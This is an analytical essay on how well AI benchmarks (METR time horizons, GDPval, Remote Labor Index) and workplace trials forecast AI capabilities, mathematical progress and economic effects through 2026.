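Medicine offers some of the clearest comparisons between people using a model and the model alone. In a randomized trial published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, but doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

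The gap isn't inevitable. In a later trial in Nature Medicine (2025), Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about treating and managing patients. This time doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

The gap can be much larger for people without medical training. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,300 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Participants often left out important details or failed to act on a good suggestion.

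"Alone" is a little misleading here, because a person had already chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is a large part of a doctor's job. If a model can't get those facts from a worried patient, that is partly a weakness of the model. All three experiments also used models released by 2024, so the gap may now be a different size. But Merali found a similar pattern in office work, where better models produced better answers alone but not when people used them.

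An AI tool can also help a worker without being able to do the job alone. Early versions of GitHub Copilot were far from able to do a programmer's job, yet developers who used them completed more pull requests.

The objection therefore largely holds against forecasts based on one trial of one model. Trials still provide some of the data forecasters need, such as how long people spend checking the AI's work. They would be more useful if researchers also recorded how often that work was good enough to use unchanged.

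### How much paid work AI can do alone

GDPval scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of tasks. *GDPval*, a 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, put the best score at about 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9%.

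If reviewing still takes 109 minutes and a tie counts as a success, the formula implies that an expert with GPT-5.5 would need about 170 minutes for a 404-minute task. That is 2.4 times as fast as working without AI, whereas GPT-4o would have slowed the expert down on these tasks two years earlier. The gain may be somewhat smaller, because the original calculation counted only beating the expert as a success. The judgments are also partly subjective, since experts comparing the same work agreed only 71% of the time.

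AI looks much less impressive on a different test of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, architectural plans and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. Three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the majority decides.

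The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives the figure as 15.8%. With so few projects, chance could move the score by four or five percentage points either way, but that is too little to explain a sixfold rise.

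However, some of the rise may come from a better set-up. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer agents also worked with a second AI that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. The new set-up is a fair way to test what AI can do now, but it makes the comparison with 2025 less exact.

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare AI with a paid professional, so the kind of work must matter a great deal. Many GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index more often require 3D models, video or audio, which the agent has to make with specialized software. Neither score measures the share of the economy that AI could automate, because neither test is a representative sample of all jobs.

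The freelance projects also show why checking AI work can take a lot of effort. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried using instead of people approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges.

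*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, covers a much wider range of occupations. An early version had data on just over 3,000 job tasks, and the July 2026 version has 6,648. The researchers started with the US government's list of occupational tasks and kept those for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then used AI to write specific examples of each task and tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 on them.

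People with experience in each job rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

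If that trend continues, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They consider this an upper limit, because computing power may grow more slowly in future. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has sped up since October 2025 makes that limit less convincing. Mertens and colleagues' study includes no model released after August 2025, so it can't show whether the trend has already changed.

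The set-up probably makes AI look more capable than it would be in a real job. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. One task, which a participant said would take a week, was to design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer. A good 700-word plan is useful, but someone who spent a week on this would probably also talk to managers, negotiate with the union and write the materials.

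### Rising tides and crashing waves

Mertens and colleagues describe AI progress as "crashing waves" when AI goes quickly from failing at almost all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at almost all of them, and as a "rising tide" when it gradually improves at short and long tasks together. They found a rising tide, but think METR's data look more like crashing waves.

The difference depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Both groups describe this with a curve:

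log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀(time the task takes a person)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Mertens and colleagues estimated that b is −0.27 for their own tasks and −1.08 for METR's, which are mostly in software and research. For a model that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, these slopes give the following success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | With METR's slope | With MIT's slope |
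|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 75% | 57% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 25% | 43% |
| 100 hours | 10% | 37% |

If a better model can do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 75% on METR's slope, but only to 57% on MIT's. The same growth in task length can therefore mean a large change for workers or a small one.

This also explains why, in the MIT study, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's usual figure for time horizons, while success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When the curve is nearly flat, a small improvement in success rates at every length produces a very large increase in the length of task that models can do at a given rate, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

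They tested several explanations for the difference in slopes. The slope in METR's data was still −0.99 without the shortest tasks, some of which take seconds. Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but their typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining many models could also hide steep curves, but the curves for individual models were mostly flat too.

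Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer, and one wrong step may make a long piece of programming fail, whereas a report with a weak paragraph can still be good enough to use. But subject matter can't be the full explanation, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs in their data was −0.29, almost the same as the average. The format probably also matters, since rating a short written answer is very different from running a program to see whether it works.

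Other tests give conflicting results on how task length affects success. The Center for AI Safety found that success on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents could take minutes to do some work that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. On GDPval, by contrast, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

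The title of MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) is therefore too strong. METR's steep curve could be right for programming even if progress is more gradual in other work. Programming matters more than its share of jobs suggests because of its role in AI research.

Gradual progress could also have sudden effects. In the 60-minute example, using AI starts to save time once its success rate passes 25%, and checking its work stops being worthwhile at about 96%. A company might ignore AI for years while the technology steadily improves, then change how it works within months of AI passing one of these points.

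### What the tests leave out

Economists can accept all of these scores and still expect people to remain necessary. Most jobs involve finding out what needs doing, working with others and taking responsibility for the result, and tests of AI working alone mostly leave these out.

The people who build the tests largely agree. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires direct contact with clients, such as tutoring. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed OpenAI's benchmark, the Remote Labor Index and a similar benchmark called APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but say the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

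Patwardhan and colleagues found some direct evidence that missing context matters. When they shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out what it needed to know. This weakness may be temporary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer model that fills in routine gaps itself and asks questions when the answer could change the result. It reports that the model completed 41.4% of AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for its predecessor. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, and a human colleague would often already know what the model has to ask.

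The economists' reply is a good reason not to read 84.9% on GDPval as the share of professional work that AI can take over. It is a weaker defense of uplift trials as forecasts, because the worker in a trial already knows the company, talks to colleagues and decides what to do. The result therefore can't show whether AI could do those things itself. Better evidence would come from giving AI a vague request and access to a company's files and staff, then seeing whether it delivered something the company could use.

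Unlike context and coordination, responsibility may keep people in a job without limiting what AI can do. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured capability rather than adoption, which also depends on regulation and the cost of fitting AI into a business. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, AI can't replace the doctor, however good it is at choosing the drug.

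## Which evidence forecast the events of 2025 and 2026

By the end of July 2025, METR had published both a chart of rapidly rising time horizons and a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Someone who relied on the chart would have expected a very different 2026 from someone who relied on the trial. Enough happened over the next 16 months to test both expectations.

### Rules for the comparison

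Two hypothetical readers at the end of July 2025 know only the research published by then. The benchmark reader assumes that AI's test scores will keep improving at their long-run rate, and that its other abilities and the economy will follow. The field reader assumes that AI's effects on real work will stay close to those found in existing studies.

An expectation counts as a miss if it gets the direction wrong or is more than double or less than half the actual figure. Readers make no forecast on subjects their evidence doesn't cover. The outcomes are those known by early December 2026.

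Nobody wrote these forecasts down in 2025, and anyone who now chooses the outcomes to test them against already knows what happened. A fair comparison needs both mathematical results, which would favor benchmarks, and national statistics, which would favor field evidence. The two readers are also more naive than most real readers. METR had warned against generalizing from either its chart or its trial.

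### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes four steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
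4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. On METR's curve, GPT-5 should therefore succeed at about 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

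### The 2025 trend and what followed

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If this continued, in less than five years AI agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

Grok 4 had the longest published horizon at the end of July 2025, at 1 hour 50 minutes. The benchmark reader could extend the trend with a simple formula:

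expected horizon = 110 minutes × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

METR published new estimates in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a work week. The length of tasks that models could do was now doubling every 3.6 months.

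| Assumption in July 2025 | Expected horizon, November 2026 | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No more progress | 1.8 hours | 22 times too short |
| Doubling every seven months | 9 hours | 4.5 times too short |
| Doubling every four months | 29 hours | 1.4 times too short |

METR's long-run trend therefore implied much slower progress than occurred. The four-month rate would have been more accurate, and there was already some reason to consider it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the published version of METR's research, noted that progress may have sped up since 2024. Part of the later speed-up may come from AI helping to build its successors, as METR estimated was happening at Anthropic.

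Others who extended the trend expected too much. Commenters on tdo's post pointed out that a graph based on *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, at only one hour. *AI 2027* also predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%.

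A predicted slowdown in progress has not happened so far. *METR Time Horizons* calculated in early 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a large share of spending on computing power. But in November METR found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year.

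### Measurement near the top of the test

A horizon of 40 hours is much less certain than one of two hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Todd notes that the longest task took 30 hours, and a model that succeeds at nearly everything fails too rarely to show at what task length its success rate drops. METR added longer tasks for its November update, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still concluded that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

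Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a consistent error in these estimates could plausibly make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon measured at 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the same error would affect the 2025 horizons, so it would hardly change the growth rate. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had hired more capable people for the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate.

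The choice of statistical model matters less. METR (2026) calculated in March that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

Doubling the horizon may also require more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons could have grown unusually fast while models passed through this range, even if the models were improving at a constant rate. The best models had left the range by July 2025, so this effect can't explain the rapid growth since then.

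### How forecasters did on benchmarks

Superforecasters have a good general record, but they did badly on AI benchmarks. The 2022 tournament in which they and AI experts failed to agree about economic growth also included shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

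| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but on average the experts thought the actual results about 2.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

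Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the participants' combined forecasts did not clearly beat it. Although both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests, they overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by machines, which companies had to build and pay for. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes to be removed in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million.

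AI enthusiasts did much better on benchmarks in a later survey. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI, forecast what would happen by the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
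| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Only one of the five benchmark forecasts was too high, and all five were within a factor of two of the actual result. Forecasts of other outcomes were less accurate. People who expected rapid progress still underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

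These forecasters predicted one year ahead, whereas those in the tournament predicted about three, so the comparison can't show that enthusiasts are better forecasters. It does show that benchmark scores can be fairly predictable a year ahead.

### Open problems in mathematics

Predicting test scores from earlier test scores is fairly easy. Open problems in mathematics are a harder check on whether benchmarks can forecast progress, because a model can't have memorized answers that nobody knows yet.

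In July 2025, someone following benchmarks knew that AI had just solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and that scores on FrontierMath's much harder problems were rising. They could reasonably have expected AI to make some contribution to research by the end of 2026. When Epoch AI launched a benchmark of unsolved problems as part of its *FrontierMath* project, it also thought AI would probably soon solve problems that no person had solved.

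AI then went much further in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a model had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about the pattern of prime numbers.

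A count of solved problems can overstate progress, since some problems are open only because few people have tried them. In a well-known list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. People had solved some of these years earlier without the list's editor knowing (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, avoided much of this problem by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. In the six months before December 2026, 32 of the top 100 were resolved, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. If the benchmark reader had expected AI to double that record pace, the forecast for six months would have been four problems, an eighth of the actual number.

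Many mathematicians were surprised too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of OpenAI's results was "complete science fiction".

A reader who relied on workplace trials had almost no evidence about mathematics, because the main trials had studied support agents, writers, consultants and programmers. METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, but anyone who concluded from this that AI could do little for experts would have been badly wrong.

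### Work without an answer key

Progress was slower on work that requires judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

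AI's judgment still improved somewhat. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But someone who relied on benchmark scores and expected judgment to improve as fast as coding would have expected too much. Someone who relied on workplace evidence would have known how much time people spent checking AI's work and explaining context to it, and would have made a more accurate forecast.

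Internal company data suggest a similar gap. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its employees' work, and 41 times as long as Google's. For example, if benchmark scores implied a 33-hour horizon for a model, OpenAI's measurements would imply a one-hour horizon.

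Naam also found that the gap was growing, because the horizon on real work at OpenAI had since June risen much more slowly than the forecasts. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a time horizon as a measure of how much real work AI can do.

However, the benchmark figures in this comparison are extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. The company data may also have selection bias, because employees may give models harder and vaguer tasks of the same length as the models improve. Suppose a model's success rate on two-hour tasks rises from 60% to 90% for clear tasks and from 20% to 50% for vague ones. If employees switch entirely from clear tasks to vague ones, the recorded success rate falls from 60% to 50%, even though the model has improved at both.

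### National productivity

In July 2025, an economist relying on workplace evidence would probably have expected AI to have little visible effect on national productivity by the end of 2026. Trials had found gains in some tasks and a slowdown in others, and Danish records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours. An economist who relied on benchmark scores and expected the economy to keep up with them would have predicted a clear acceleration in productivity growth.

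Economists who relied on workplace evidence were right to expect a small effect on productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper for the US central bank, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far. US productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predated the spread of generative AI. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the models released that autumn.

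The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

Productivity growth of 2.1% doesn't show how much AI contributed. AI could have added nothing, or it could have added 0.5 points to growth that would otherwise have been 1.6%. A very large effect is much harder to reconcile with the figure. If AI had tripled the earlier rate of about 1.5%, productivity would have grown by 4.5%, unless something else had sharply reduced growth.

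The advances in mathematics would hardly appear in these statistics anyway, because gross domestic product mostly measures what people buy, and a proof that anyone can read for free adds almost nothing to it directly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, though he expected some of the ideas to become useful once people understood them.

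AI affected the economy in other ways. Carollo and colleagues found that spending on data centers had surged, raising the prices of goods such as memory chips. Software prices had also risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and together these increases were large enough to push up overall inflation. Neither test scores nor workplace trials would have shown this, because the price increases came from building and selling AI rather than from using it at work.

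AI companies' revenue also grew faster than even enthusiasts expected, but the three companies' $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 was equal to only about 0.1% of US GDP. Revenue could have doubled several times without much effect on national productivity.

### Does each kind of evidence forecast its own target?

The table compares the two readers' expectations and includes the speed of experienced programmers. These programmers were probably faster with AI by 2026, but METR's second trial could not show by how much.

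| Subject | Benchmark reader in July 2025 | Field reader in July 2025 | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks AI does half the time | 9 hours (miss, too low) | No forecast | About 40 hours |
| Famous mathematical problems | A few solved (miss, too low) | No forecast | 32 of the top 100 resolved in six months |
| Work that needs judgment | As good as people (miss, too high) | Still needs people (hit) | Improving, but mostly worse than people |
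| Experienced programmers | Faster with AI (hit) | Slower with AI (miss, too low) | Probably faster |
| US productivity | Clear acceleration (miss, too high) | Little visible effect (hit) | Small effect |

The field reader got two forecasts right and one wrong, and the benchmark reader got one right and four wrong. This tally overstates how well field evidence predicted events, because the field reader made no forecast on the two subjects where AI surprised people most. The benchmark reader correctly expected a lot of progress on those subjects but got the amount wrong. Extending METR's trend gave a time horizon 4.5 times too short, while assuming no progress would have made it 22 times too short.

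One explanation for these results is that benchmarks are better for forecasting what AI can do, while field evidence is better for forecasting its effects on work and the economy. This explanation fits the results on time horizons, mathematics and national productivity quite well.

For programmers, METR's first trial was strong field evidence about AI at work, but a prediction based on it of how similar programmers would do a year later would probably have been wrong. Someone relying on benchmark scores would have been right to expect better models to help them more. Earlier trials of GitHub Copilot were a better guide, since they found a gain close to the one from agents at Microsoft in 2026. This may be a coincidence, because the two gains are measured from different starting points.

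Work that needs judgment also doesn't fit this explanation. Designing a useful test is a capability, but field evidence was a better guide than benchmarks to whether AI could do it. Benchmarks may forecast only the abilities that resemble the tasks they contain.

Another possible explanation for the two readers' success is how quickly their targets change. National productivity growth rarely changes much in 16 months, so someone who had never read a trial could have forecast it correctly by assuming no change. AI's abilities were improving quickly, so extending almost any trend would have produced a better forecast than assuming no improvement. The correct productivity forecast is therefore weak evidence that workplace trials can forecast the economy. A better test would be a year in which trial results implied a large change in productivity, or in which productivity changed sharply for some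 other reason.

### Checkable problems, a single period and late effects

Mathematics may be an unusually favorable test for benchmarks because a proof is either right or wrong. Leech and colleagues report a complete, computer-checked proof for 42% of OpenAI's results. Mathematics is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

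If so, the 2026 results show that benchmarks can forecast progress on other problems with checkable answers, but not that they can forecast capability in general. This limit matters for transformative AI because scientists also have to choose which questions to study, often without knowing for years whether they chose well. METR's task of designing a useful test is closer to that work than proving a theorem is.

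A problem with a checkable answer can still be hard. Generations of mathematicians could have recognized a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis but failed to find one. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI wasn't mainly searching for single examples that disprove a claim. Much of software engineering and AI research also involves results a computer can check, so fast progress on such work could have large effects even if judgment improves slowly.

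The comparison also covers only one period of 16 months. Its five subjects are not independent, since the same improvements in AI models lengthened time horizons and helped solve mathematical problems. If progress had stalled in late 2025, the benchmark reader would have been wrong about both. The 2022 tournament adds some evidence from an earlier period, when people also expected too little progress on benchmarks, but the two periods partly overlap. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

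Economists' success in forecasting productivity may not last, because AI's economic effects could be delayed. Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2026 and its contribution doubled every year. It would add 0.2 points in 2027, which would still be hard to notice, but 1.6 points by 2030. Someone who forecast "no visible effect" each year would be right at first but badly wrong by 2030.

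Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting effects are likely, and that most of the change is still to come. They found that AI use was growing rapidly, although most firms used it lightly or not at all. This pattern is consistent with the early part of a slow transition, but also with firms having tried AI and found few good uses for it. If the effects are merely delayed, productivity should rise first in the firms and industries that use AI most, and the gains should grow as they use it more. If heavy users still show little improvement after several years with much better models, delay will be a much less convincing explanation.
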